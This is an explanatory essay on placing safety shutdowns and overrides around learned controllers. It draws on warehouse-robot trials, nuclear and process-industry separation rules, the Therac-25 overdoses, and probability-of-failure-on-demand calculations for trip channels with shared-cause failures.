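# Where safety shutdown and override mechanisms should sit in systems with learned controllers

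## What are a learned controller, a safety shutdown and an override?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat reads a temperature and switches a boiler; an autopilot reads airspeed and attitude and moves the control surfaces. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote the rule for doing this. A learned controller gets its rule from training, in which a program adjusts the numerical weights of a model, usually a neural network, until the model's commands resemble good examples or earn a high score. A safety shutdown brings the machine to a harmless condition when a specified hazard appears. An override replaces or changes the controller's command, whatever the controller outputs. Shutdowns and overrides existed long before learned controllers. But because a shutdown is also a rule that connects measurements to an action,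 developers can now choose whether to train it into the model or build it separately.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists self-driving vehicles, avionics, unmanned aerial and underwater vehicles and mobile robots among the systems in which developers now use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In some machines, the network labels what a camera has picked up and a hand-written program steers. In others, the network issues the commands. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes tests in which trained networks controlled a delivery robot and a four-legged robot, and warehouse robots have reached the same stage of testing.

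### A warehouse robot with a network and a scanner

A low, wheeled robot carries goods through a warehouse. A neural network drives it from camera images. A laser scanner monitors the floor around it and cuts the motor power when someone comes too close. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested a nearly identical robot in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, working with the chip company NVIDIA at the research centre of Idealworks, a robot maker.

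Their network takes an image from a single colour camera, plus some information about the route and the robot's own motion, and returns a forward speed and a turning speed five to eight times a second. This mapping from observation to command is the policy, written a = π(o; θ), where o is the observation, a is the command and θ is the weights, the numbers learned in training.

The developers first trained a network to imitate drives by Nav2, a widely used, hand-written navigation program. Imitation training looks for the θ that minimises the average gap between the network's commands and the demonstrator's. They then froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one that corrects the first. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in simulation, collects rewards and penalties, and shifts θ toward whatever raises the expected total. Neither the gap nor the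 total reflects people's safety unless the demonstrations or the reward include it. The finished policy has no line of code that reads "slow down near a person", so if the robot does slow down, that behaviour is encoded somewhere in the weights.

The best policy reached an average of 91.7% of its goals across four test scenarios, compared with 100% for the hand-built navigation system that Idealworks sells. This was a trial, and the company still had to satisfy ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, before production use.

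Abi Hana and colleagues also counted how often the safety scanner stopped the robot. On a course blocked by parked robots and dollies, a policy trained only in NVIDIA's simulated environments set off 20.6 protective stops per trial. The best policy set off 4.4, and the hand-built system set off none. These counts measure how often each controller drove the robot close enough to something to trigger the scanner. They give an idea of how much a learned policy can depend on the safety equipment around it, but they don't estimate how many injuries the stops prevented.

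### What happens when the scanner fires

Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019), which covers a range of commercial factory robots, describes the circuit behind such a stop. The circuit works the same way whether the navigation software was trained or written by a programmer. The scanner stores eight sets of zones. If the robot is moving faster than 300 mm/s and a person or object enters the active zone, the scanner triggers the emergency-stop circuit. The robot decelerates, relays remove power from the drive motors after a short delay, and holding brakes engage. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, as opposed to a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately.

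The whole arrangement is a safety function, meaning a stated hazard (someone in the robot's path) and an action that deals with it. In a second safety function on the same robots, a safety core calculates the speed from redundant wheel sensors, and the emergency-stop circuit opens if the speed exceeds 2,100 mm/s forwards or 300 mm/s in reverse. This is a simple example of a trip, an automatic shutdown that occurs when a measured quantity crosses a fixed limit. The monitor is the component that makes the comparison and so determines whether the controller may keep control.

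A safety function protects only against the hazard its designers specified. Omron warns that when the robot turns on the spot, an obstacle in its path of rotation will not trigger a stop, and that the scanner is meant to detect objects at least 190 mm tall. Such gaps may be relevant to the Idealworks results, where the best policy still had 0.24 collisions per trial on the obstacle course with a safety scanner on board.

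A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or contained. A warehouse robot is usually in a safe state when its motors are off and its brakes are on. The safe state is harder to define for the hospital robot in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which shares narrow corridors with emergency stretchers. If it stops in a corridor, it blocks the stretchers. The better fallback is to drive into a side room, wait, and come out again. Reaching a safe state can therefore require the machine to keep moving, and then something has to steer it.

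How the robot leaves the safe state also matters. Omron's LD series robots restore motor power automatically two seconds after a protective stop from the scanner, but after an emergency stop, a person must first press a button on the robot.

A spurious trip occurs when the scanner stops the robot although no hazard is present, perhaps because a strip of packing film drifted through the zone. Spurious trips can be hard to recognise from the outside. In the Idealworks trials, the best policy set off 0.10 protective stops per trial on an empty floor, or about three in thirty runs. The count alone does not show whether those stops were spurious or whether the policy steered toward a wall and the scanner worked as intended.

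The scanner's stop is also an override, because the wheels will not turn even if the network keeps outputting one metre per second. Less abrupt overrides include a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe, and a backup controller, simpler than the learned one, which can take over the driving when the monitor withdraws control. People can also override the system. Omron supplies a joystick for driving the robot by hand, with a trigger that bypasses the scanner's zone detection so that the operator can drive at speed near obstacles. An operator who squeezes the trigger overrides the navigation software and suspends a safety function at the same time.

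### The four parts of a shutdown

"The scanner stops the robot" runs together four things that a designer can place separately.

- **Sensing the hazard.** Some device has to produce a signal that differs when a person is near.
- **Deciding.** Something compares the signal with a limit.
- **Acting.** Something slows the wheels or removes their power.
- **Authority over the limit.** Somebody, or some program, can change the size of the zone or the speed threshold, or switch the function off.

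The settings of a safety shutdown deserve as much attention as its other parts, though engineers tend to discuss them less. Even a perfectly reliable relay gives no protection once somebody has set the size of the protective zone to zero. If a customer reprograms the safety components or changes their parameters, Omron makes that customer responsible for a new risk assessment and for declaring the modified robot compliant.

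In practice, the sensor and the decision to stop can belong to different systems. Above 300 mm/s, the scanner on an Omron robot detects an obstacle, determines that the robot must stop and triggers the stop. Below that speed, the scanner's protective zones no longer apply, and the navigation software, which is not safety equipment, uses the scanner's data to detect and avoid obstacles. Someone watching the robot halt in front of a pallet could not tell whether the scanner or the software had stopped it.

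The opposite mixture is also possible. The safety scanner and relays may be separate from the navigation computer, while that computer selects which of the eight zones the scanner uses. A fault in the navigation software could then select a short zone at high speed, and the scanner would monitor the wrong area. The shutdown's deciding part therefore depends on the controller, even though the shutdown would look independent on a parts list.

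### Three places to put them

A policy can learn to stop, which puts the stop in its trained weights. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, a delivery robot's network receives colour and depth images, and people train it by intervening as it drives. In one test, an emergency stop, a person who was outside the robot's view suddenly appears in front of it and leaves after two seconds. The same network steers and brakes, so the stop needs no extra hardware. The network can in principle use everything in the image, including cues that a laser scanner that sweeps a single plane cannot detect. But the stop shares its camera, computer and weights with the driving, so a dirty lens, for example, affects both.

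A hand-written program around the policy can check or alter each command before it reaches the motors. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulated warehouse of 25 by 20 metres in which every learned planner drives through the same low-level controller, twenty times a second, with speed clamped at 0.50 m/s. If a command exceeds that speed, the clamp sends 0.50 m/s instead. The versions with a safety filter also keep the robot out of two circles, each with a radius of 1.5 metres, in the busiest corridor. The filter has to keep |p − c| ≥ 1.5, where p is the robot's position and c is the centre of a circle. The designers drew the circles larger than the shelves they represent to leave a margin.

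Rules like these apply whatever the policy's weights are, so they are already outside the policy. They still need a correct value for p. If they run on the same computer and use the same position estimate as the policy, a crash or a bad estimate can make both fail. Omron's advice for loading docks and stairs reflects this concern: customers can draw a forbidden area on the robot's digital map, but should also put up a physical barrier that the laser will detect, at least 190 mm tall and preferably 250 mm.

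The shutdown can have its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the machine, separate from the controller's. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2023) lists the robot computer, a safety PLC and the contactors for "Safe Torque Off" as distinct parts inside the chassis. A safety PLC is a programmable controller reserved for safety functions, and a contactor is a heavy electrical switch. Safe Torque Off prevents the motor from producing a turning force. In Omron's design, relay logic sits between the battery and the motor amplifiers.

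Separate power is harder to arrange on a small vehicle with one battery, so designers usually make loss of power harmless instead. On the Omron robots, a person needs battery power to release the wheel brakes, so a flat battery leaves the robot braked. An aircraft or a hospital ventilator has no comparable safe state when it loses power.

| Part of the shutdown | Trained weights | Software around the policy | Separate equipment |
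|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The policy's own camera | A position estimate or map, often shared with navigation | A safety scanner, redundant wheel sensors |
| Deciding | Whatever the network computes from the image | A written rule, such as a speed clamp | A comparison in the scanner or safety PLC |
| Acting | The network outputs zero speed | The program replaces the command | Relays cut motor power and brakes engage |
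| Changing the limit | Retraining | Anyone who can edit or update the program | Anyone who can unlock the settings or rewire the circuit |

A robot can, and probably should, combine the mechanisms in all three columns: a policy that brakes smoothly for people, a clamp on its speed, and a scanner for when both fail. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook for software engineers, recommends treating every trained model as an unreliable component and building safety into the system around it. His chapter *Safety* lists both guardrails outside the model and an independent system that detects mistakes and intervenes. Engineers had reasons to separate safety from control well before neural networks.

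### Two meanings of "hard-wired"

Strictly, a hard-wired shutdown is one built from physical parts or fixed logic, such as relays, valves or wires that open a circuit, but people often use the term to mean only that the controller cannot change the shutdown. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a valve on a tank of flammable gas releases gas before the pressure can get high enough for a violent rupture. If the valve is spring-loaded, the spring performs the sensing, decision and action, and whoever can reach the adjusting screw has authority over the limit.

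In the loose sense, any fixed rule that the policy cannot alter counts as hard-wired, including the 0.50 m/s clamp and a forbidden area on a map. Both are ordinary software, and a technician with the right login could remove either remotely. A safety PLC falls between the two senses because it is separate equipment but runs a program. Omron's robots also mix hardware and software. Omron says that hardware or electronic circuitry performs the main safety functions of the LD series and firmware handles some diagnostics, while the core that computes the robot's speed runs safety-rated embedded software.

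The difference matters most for the fourth part of the shutdown. A bad software update or a network intruder can change a rule that is hard-wired only in the loose sense. Changing a relay circuit takes a person with tools, which protects against tampering but also makes a wrong limit harder to correct. Freezing a policy's weights does not make a learned stop hard-wired in either sense, because the weights contain no stated limit that anyone could read and check, only a tendency to brake in situations that resemble the training data.

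### What remains to decide

The warehouse robot leaves three questions open. Should the stop depend on the trained weights, on something that works regardless of the weights, or on both? What would justify the answer, given that separate scanners and relays cost money and sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily? And who should a requirement bind? The 300 mm/s threshold, for instance, comes from EN 1525, a European standard for driverless trucks that required personnel detection only above that speed. Omron sets the threshold at 225 mm/s on some of its models. If accidents showed that 300 mm/s was too fast, a regulator could order every manufacturer to lower the threshold, or could state the protection that people near the robot must have and let each manufacturer decide how to provide it.

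## Why do engineered plants keep safety functions apart from the controller?

Decades before learned controllers existed, engineers of reactors and chemical plants wanted a separate set of equipment that could stop the plant, even though their controllers were only relays, valves and, later, ordinary programs. US nuclear regulations and the international standard for process plants later made this separation a requirement, although both allow some sharing between the control and shutdown systems.

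### What the rules require

A nuclear power plant has a control system, which moves rods in and out of the core to hold the power where the operators want it. It also has a protection system, which shuts the reactor down if, for example, the coolant pressure gets too high. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, set minimum requirements for both. Under Criterion 24, the protection system must still meet all its reliability, redundancy and independence requirements if any single part of the control system fails, or if any single part shared by the two systems fails or technicians take it out of service.

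Designers may share parts between the control and protection systems, but they usually need extra equipment to meet that condition. Suppose a reactor has three pressure sensors, trips when any two read high, and also feeds one of the three to the control system. If the shared sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure, so one fault has disabled a protection channel and pushed the reactor towards its limit. The trip now depends on both remaining sensors. If either fails, the reactor won't trip, and Criterion 21 does not allow a single failure to remove the protection. A fourth sensor solves the problem, because two would still work after the shared one and another had failed.

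Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or into another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable, if it loses its connection, electric power or compressed air, or if fire, steam or radiation reaches it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires plants to follow either the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or an older standard, IEEE 279, depending largely on when it licensed them. It plans to add the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 30 October 2026 as the date for the final rule.

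A draft guide to that edition, the NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), applies independence to the whole path from the sensor to the device that acts, so no step may rely on a redundant channel or an outside system. It emphasizes data links because a fault can travel along them. One solution the NRC staff would accept for keeping intruders out is a hardware device that lets the safety system send data to other computers but not receive any from them.

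Refineries, chemical works and paper mills follow IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, flows and levels steady, from the safety instrumented system, which acts on specified hazards. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, its own logic solver (the device that decides) and its own final elements, such as shut-off valves. On a pressure vessel, for example, a controller might adjust one valve, while separate logic with its own pressure sensor closes another if the pressure gets too high. The control system can still count towards safety, but only to a limited extent, as the *Functional Safety Podcast* from the consultancy Kenexis explains.

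### The controller may cause the hazard

Many shutdown systems exist because controllers fail. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the rod controls, such as an accidental withdrawal of the rods. If the same equipment moved the rods and triggered the shutdown, one fault could both raise the power and disable the protection.

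A controller can also undo a shutdown that has started correctly, for example by reopening a valve that the safety system has just closed. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1996) asks for physical separation, electrical isolation and independence so that control functions cannot stop or impede a safety function once it begins. It also says that safety functions must not interfere with control during normal operation.

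Separate equipment can still fail together. Two computers in different rooms may run the same flawed program, and one flood may reach both. Criterion 22 therefore requires diversity "to the extent practical". The regulation's introduction still lists systematic, simultaneous failures of redundant equipment among the matters needing further development. The NRC staff's draft requires designers to address common-cause failures but accepts measures other than diversity, case by case. Engineers agree more about the need for separation than about how to prove that separate equipment won't fail at the same time.

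### Small functions are easier to test and to freeze

The reactor trip with four sensors has only sixteen combinations of "high" and "not high". Eleven should trip the reactor and five should not, and a technician can try them all. Real sensors drift and respond late, so the tests must also cover the switching point and the delay, but the list of tests is still short. In *The Therac-25*, her look back at a series of radiation overdoses, Leveson (2017) recalls that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use, so the failures that remained were mostly due to random wear.

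Testing can show that a function meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. For example, Omron's warehouse scanner could pass every test and still miss a low object on the floor.

Engineers can also change the controller without changing a separate safety function. When one program does both jobs, any change to the controller may alter the shutdown, so the team has to test both again.

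However, a frozen scanner zone protects people only if the robot also has a fixed speed limit. A robot's stopping distance is roughly vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.7 metres to stop, and one moving at 1.5 m/s needs more than 1.4 metres. If a navigation update raises the speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s, the robot can no longer stop within a frozen zone of one metre. The overspeed trip on Omron's robots provides the fixed speed limit.

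### Loss of power can cause the trip

In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the current stops, the rods fall in, whether the cause is a broken wire, a dead power supply or a deliberate trip. If a motor had to drive the rods in after a signal, a broken wire could leave them out, and operators might not notice until they needed to stop the reactor. The drawback of the fail-safe design is that a loose connector can shut the plant down unnecessarily.

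Fail-safe wiring handles missing signals but does little about wrong ones, because a sensor that reads low while the pressure is high appears to be working. The plant also still needs power after a trip, because the core keeps producing heat. Criterion 17 requires an onsite and an offsite electricity supply, each with enough capacity to keep the core cooled in an accident without the other.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

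The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

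*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how the safeguards changed between models. On the earlier Therac-20, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. Independent circuits checked the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks, which block an action unless a condition holds, guarded the rest of the machine. On the Therac-25, AECL gave most of this work to software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

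Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Accident | Estimated dose and outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 rads; the patient lost a breast and the use of one arm | Unknown |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 rads; severe hip damage, though the patient died of cancer | Unproven; AECL suspected a switch, and Leveson and Turner think software more likely |
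| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure; lasting skin damage and minor disability | Unknown |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 rads; paralysis, and death after five months | Editing fault |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 rads when AECL recreated the fault; death after three weeks | Editing fault |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 rads; death within three months of a patient who already had terminal cancer | Counter fault |

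At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and finished within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam, but it cleared a flag too early in that period and then did not detect later edits. Another part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons.

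The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and, in the March accident, a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The radiation had saturated the dose sensors, so they read low. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused, and the beam hit the patient again. The machine had an automatic cut-off, but it triggered only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

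The fault behind the second Yakima accident was a counter that could hold only the values 0 to 255. The program checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes, and the full beam came on with the turntable in a position that staff used only when aligning the patient by the light of a lamp.

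The best evidence for separate safety hardware comes from the Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students started using it. The students edited their entries in unusual ways, and Borger traced the failures to the same editing fault that had killed two Therac-25 patients in Texas. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident records rarely offer a closer comparison. The interlocks had also hidden the bug, so the Therac-20's clean record was poor evidence that its software was safe to reuse.

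After the Hamilton accident, a consultant and the Canadian regulator both asked for an independent sensor on the turntable. AECL changed the switches and software instead, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. In June 1986, after the Tyler accidents, it proposed a hardware circuit to stop the beam after one excessive pulse, but the machines did not yet have the circuit when the sixth accident happened. AECL committed to the turntable sensor in February 1987, after that sixth accident. Leveson and Turner also blame weak incident reporting, poor software engineering and unrealistic risk assessments, so hardware alone would not have fixed everything. Based on the Chicago evidence, though, hardware protection would probably have saved the two patients in Tyler.

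### Objections to separation

Separate sensors, logic and valves cost money to buy and maintain. Leveson and Turner saw companies dropping hardware interlocks that they thought weren't worth the expense. That can be a reasonable judgement when the hazard is small. The NRC bases its guidance for non-power facilities, a class that includes research reactors, on the principle that most can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the protection system from other equipment, though it makes exceptions for some, such as high-power test reactors. The NRC staff would also consider alternatives to parts of IEEE 603-2018 for new reactors whose physics makes them safer. The case for separation depends on how much harm the controller could do, so a slow delivery robot may not need the same separation as a reactor.

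More safety equipment can also cause more spurious trips, which are costly and lead people to ignore warnings. One Therac-25 therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Hamilton, the operator restarted the treatment four times after the first shutdown because the display showed no dose. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents one faulty sensor from stopping the plant, though it adds parts. Making restarts harder also helps. The Canadian regulator wanted every dose-rate malfunction to force a full reset, while AECL at first only cut the number of quick restarts from five to three. Frequent stops are a good reason to repair the sensors and redesign the restart, but not to remove the protection.

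Some vendors now sell control and safety as one integrated system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) aims to help plant owners see where integration affects what it calls the "fundamental requirement for separation". Two controllers in separate cabinets may still share a network, a power supply or the workstation engineers use to edit both programs. Kenexis warns that a control system on hot standby, ready to take over when the first one fails, does not count as redundancy. If both run the same program, both contain its errors. A buyer learns more by tracing whether one fault, such as a bad update from a shared workstation, would reach both systems than by checking for separate cabinets or a spare controller.

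The safety function is often a program too, and I expect engineers to find this the hardest objection. Leveson notes that software now controls many of the hardware backups that remain. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, states in its guidance that assessing the safety of software must involve more than testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding methods also matters. Programmable safety logic therefore loses some of the advantage of the sixteen-case trip.

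A program that only has to stop a plant can be much smaller than one that has to run it. For the worst hazards, engineers can add a circuit that contains no software, as AECL eventually did for the Therac-25. A consultant inspected the machine's code for beam scanning and energy selection and found no path that would make it fail, but the code was too complex to give much confidence, so AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

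### What changes when the controller is learned

The gap in testability grows the most. A colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits. A hand-written controller may also have too many possible inputs to test, but engineers can read its rules and choose test cases around them. They can't do this for the policy on the Idealworks warehouse robot, because it has no such rules.

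IEEE 603-2018 requires safety systems to be "predictable and repeatable". The NRC staff's draft explains that the same inputs must always produce the same outputs, and that known relationships among the system's states must determine when events happen. A network with frozen weights can easily produce repeatable outputs, but it can also repeat the same dangerous mistake every time, and its weights don't give an engineer those known relationships. If the safety function is separate from the network, the strict requirement applies to that small function, and the developer doesn't have to prove the network correct.

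Keeping the safety function unchanged also matters more when the controller is learned. Retraining can shift many weights at once, so a developer who wants smoother cornering may also change how the robot behaves near people. A separate scanner and its relays can stay the same through every training run, as long as a speed limit keeps their design assumptions true.

Learned controllers may also trigger the safety equipment more often. On the Idealworks obstacle course, only the learned policies triggered the scanner. That strengthens the case for having the scanner, but it also makes the complaint about interruptions more serious.

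Other parts of the argument hardly change when the controller is learned. A relay opens on loss of power whether the controller was programmed or trained. The equipment costs about the same, and a wrongly chosen limit is just as much of a problem. Designers can also keep a separate stop while training the policy to slow down early for hazards that the scanner can't detect. Where the potential harm is serious, this training should supplement the stop rather than replace it.

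## How much risk does a separate shutdown remove?

Take a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. A learned controller runs it by adjusting an inlet valve, and about once a year the controller lets the pressure climb towards the point where the vessel would burst. Engineers call each such event a demand, because the safety function now has to work. They estimate the remaining risk with a short multiplication:

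accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safety function fails when needed. With one demand a year and a trip whose PFD is 1 in 200, the vessel bursts about once in 200 years. This calculation holds only if whatever caused the demand does not affect the trip, which is hard to ensure with a learned controller.

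### Dividing a tolerable accident rate among layers

Somebody first has to decide how often the vessel may burst. Suppose the answer is once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. Engineers rarely ask one device to deliver all of that. This vessel also has a spring-loaded relief valve, which vents gas at high pressure. If the relief valve fails on 2% of demands, the trip has to satisfy

1 per year × 0.02 × PFD ≤ 0.00001 per year, so PFD ≤ 0.0005.

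The procedure is called layer of protection analysis. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes it for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The analyst starts with an event that could lead to the accident, works out the risk reduction needed to meet the target, and converts it into a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The 0.00001 target also has to cover other causes of high pressure, such as a blocked outlet, so a calculation for the controller alone can allow the trip too high a PFD.

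IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first edition (IEC, 2003) defines them as follows.

| Level | PFD, for occasional demands | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
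| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's trip needs SIL 3. That level applies to the whole function, so an excellent logic solver can't make up for a poor valve. Besides meeting the numerical target, the function must have the minimum redundancy set by the standard. The standard also states that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. It describes single SIL 4 functions as rare in process plants, and advises designers who think they need one to consider changing the process or adding another layer of protection.

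The last column is for functions that work continuously or are needed often. HSE puts the boundary at one demand a year, so the vessel just counts as occasional. The Idealworks warehouse robot, which needed several protective stops in a single trial, is far over it. When demands are that frequent, nearly every dangerous failure is followed by a demand before a technician finds the fault, so failures per hour are the better measure.

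### One trip channel

A channel here means a complete chain of sensor, logic and shut-off valve. Its most troublesome failures are dangerous and undetected. For example, the valve may have seized open, and nobody will know until someone tests it or it has to close. Suppose such failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 114 years, and technicians test the channel once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours.

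Right after a test, the channel works. The chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The average over the year is

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2 = 0.0044.

The channel has a 0.88% chance of failing during the year, and a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret PFD as the fraction of time the function is down (*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides, Norwegian University of Science and Technology). For this channel, that is about 38 hours a year.

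With only the relief valve, the vessel would burst about once in 50 years. Adding one trip channel reduces that to about once in 11,000 years, which is still almost nine times the tolerable rate.

Testing every month instead of every year would cut the PFD to 0.00037 and meet the target without new equipment. But the formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. A technician who feeds an artificial high-pressure signal into the logic won't detect a clogged pipe leading to the sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* therefore includes separate terms in the total for failures that tests miss and for downtime during tests and repairs.

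### Two channels and their shared causes

Now add a second identical channel, so that either can shut the inlet. The trip fails only when both have failed. If their failures are unrelated, the chance of that at time t is (λt)², and the average over the year is

PFD = (λτ)²/3 = 0.000026.

This is slightly more than 0.0044 squared because the two channels age together, so both are most likely to have failed just before the annual test.

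The second channel appears to make the trip about 170 times better. However, both valves may come from the same faulty batch, or one technician may miscalibrate both sensors on the same afternoon. Engineers usually represent this with a fraction β, the share of each channel's failures that also disables the other:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 5%, unrelated failures contribute 0.000023 to the PFD and shared-cause failures contribute 0.000219, for a total of about 0.00024. Only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, but these failures account for nine-tenths of the PFD because a single shared cause can defeat the trip, whereas two unrelated failures have to coincide to do so. A third identical channel would remove nearly all of the contribution from unrelated failures but would not reduce the contribution from shared causes.

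*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives nearly the same result, 4/3·PFD² + β·PFD, where PFD is that of one channel. Shared causes therefore dominate once β exceeds 4/3 of the single-channel PFD, which for the vessel is only 0.6%. This threshold falls as the individual channels become more reliable.

Even a β of 5% may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for the transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, up from 5% and 6% in a 2013 data handbook. At 12%, the vessel's trip has a PFD of 0.00055 and misses its target. In certain equipment groups, some installations had no shared failures and others had many, so a generic β is a poor substitute for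 examining the actual plant.

Maintenance can matter more than either term. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a case with the same failure rate and test interval, in which technicians disconnect both channels for a month whenever they find a failure, while the plant keeps running. They calculate that these repairs contribute 0.00146, six times the 0.00024 above. Stopping the vessel during repairs removes this contribution.

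A shared cause can also make different layers fail together. For example, the IEC asks designers to consider whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the trip's sensors. If it could, multiplying the trip's PFD by 0.02 also understates the risk.

### The same stop inside the policy

Suppose the plant owner removes the separate trip and trains the policy to close the inlet when the pressure gets too high. In tests on randomly chosen high-pressure states, this learned stop fails 0.44% of the time, the same rate as one hardware channel. That match alone does not justify putting 0.0044 into the formula again.

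The general rule, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, state for any two items that can fail, gives a different calculation:

P(controller errs and stop fails) = P(controller errs) × P(stop fails, given that the controller erred)

For a separate trip with its own sensor, the last term stays close to 0.0044, because a seized valve is usually unrelated to why the policy let the pressure rise. The learned stop's failures are connected to the policy's because both use the same weights. For example, if a new feedstock releases gas faster than anything in the training data, the policy may misjudge the vessel's state, and the learned stop may fail to trigger for the same reason.

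If even one in twenty of the policy's dangerous errors (a hypothetical figure) also makes its stop fail, the stop's PFD is at least 0.05. That is eleven times that of the single hardware channel, however well the stop performed on random states. The developer would have to measure the real fraction on the policy's own dangerous errors, which are rare in a good policy, so collecting the evidence would be slow.

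A shared sensor can also cause the demand for a shutdown and disable the stop at the same time. This happens when the sensor sticks low, as in the reactor example, because the learned stop has no other sensor. Demands without a working stop then occur at the sensor's failure rate, which is 0.0088 a year if λ is again 10⁻⁶ per hour. Annual tests barely help, because the failure causes a demand before a test is likely to find it. When a separate trip fails, months usually pass before an unrelated demand arrives, and a test may find the failure first. IEC 61511 forbids sharing a device whose failure would cause a demand, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

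The formula λτ/2 doesn't suit the learned policy, because weights don't seize or corrode. Any flaw in them is present from the first day, and a yearly test doesn't remove it.

### How much credit an ordinary control system can get

IEC 61511 accounts for this dependence by capping the credit for a control system not built to the safety standards. The system may count as a protection layer, but its risk reduction factor must stay below 10, so its PFD is never better than 0.1. With that credit and the relief valve, the vessel would burst 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, which is 200 times the tolerable rate. Designers who want to claim more risk reduction have to build the control system to the requirements for safety systems.

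Owners often can't claim even the factor of 10. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance for fuel depots, describes a conservative approach that gives the control system no credit if its own failure can start the accident, unless the functions inside it are completely independent. The guidance lets owners relax this if they can demonstrate sufficient independence, and it calls for separate sensors and final elements before they count more than one function. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, the current edition allows one layer within the control system when that system also starts the event, and two when it doesn't. The learned stop on the vessel uses the same sensor, weights and valve as the policy that caused the demand, so I doubt it would qualify as that one layer.

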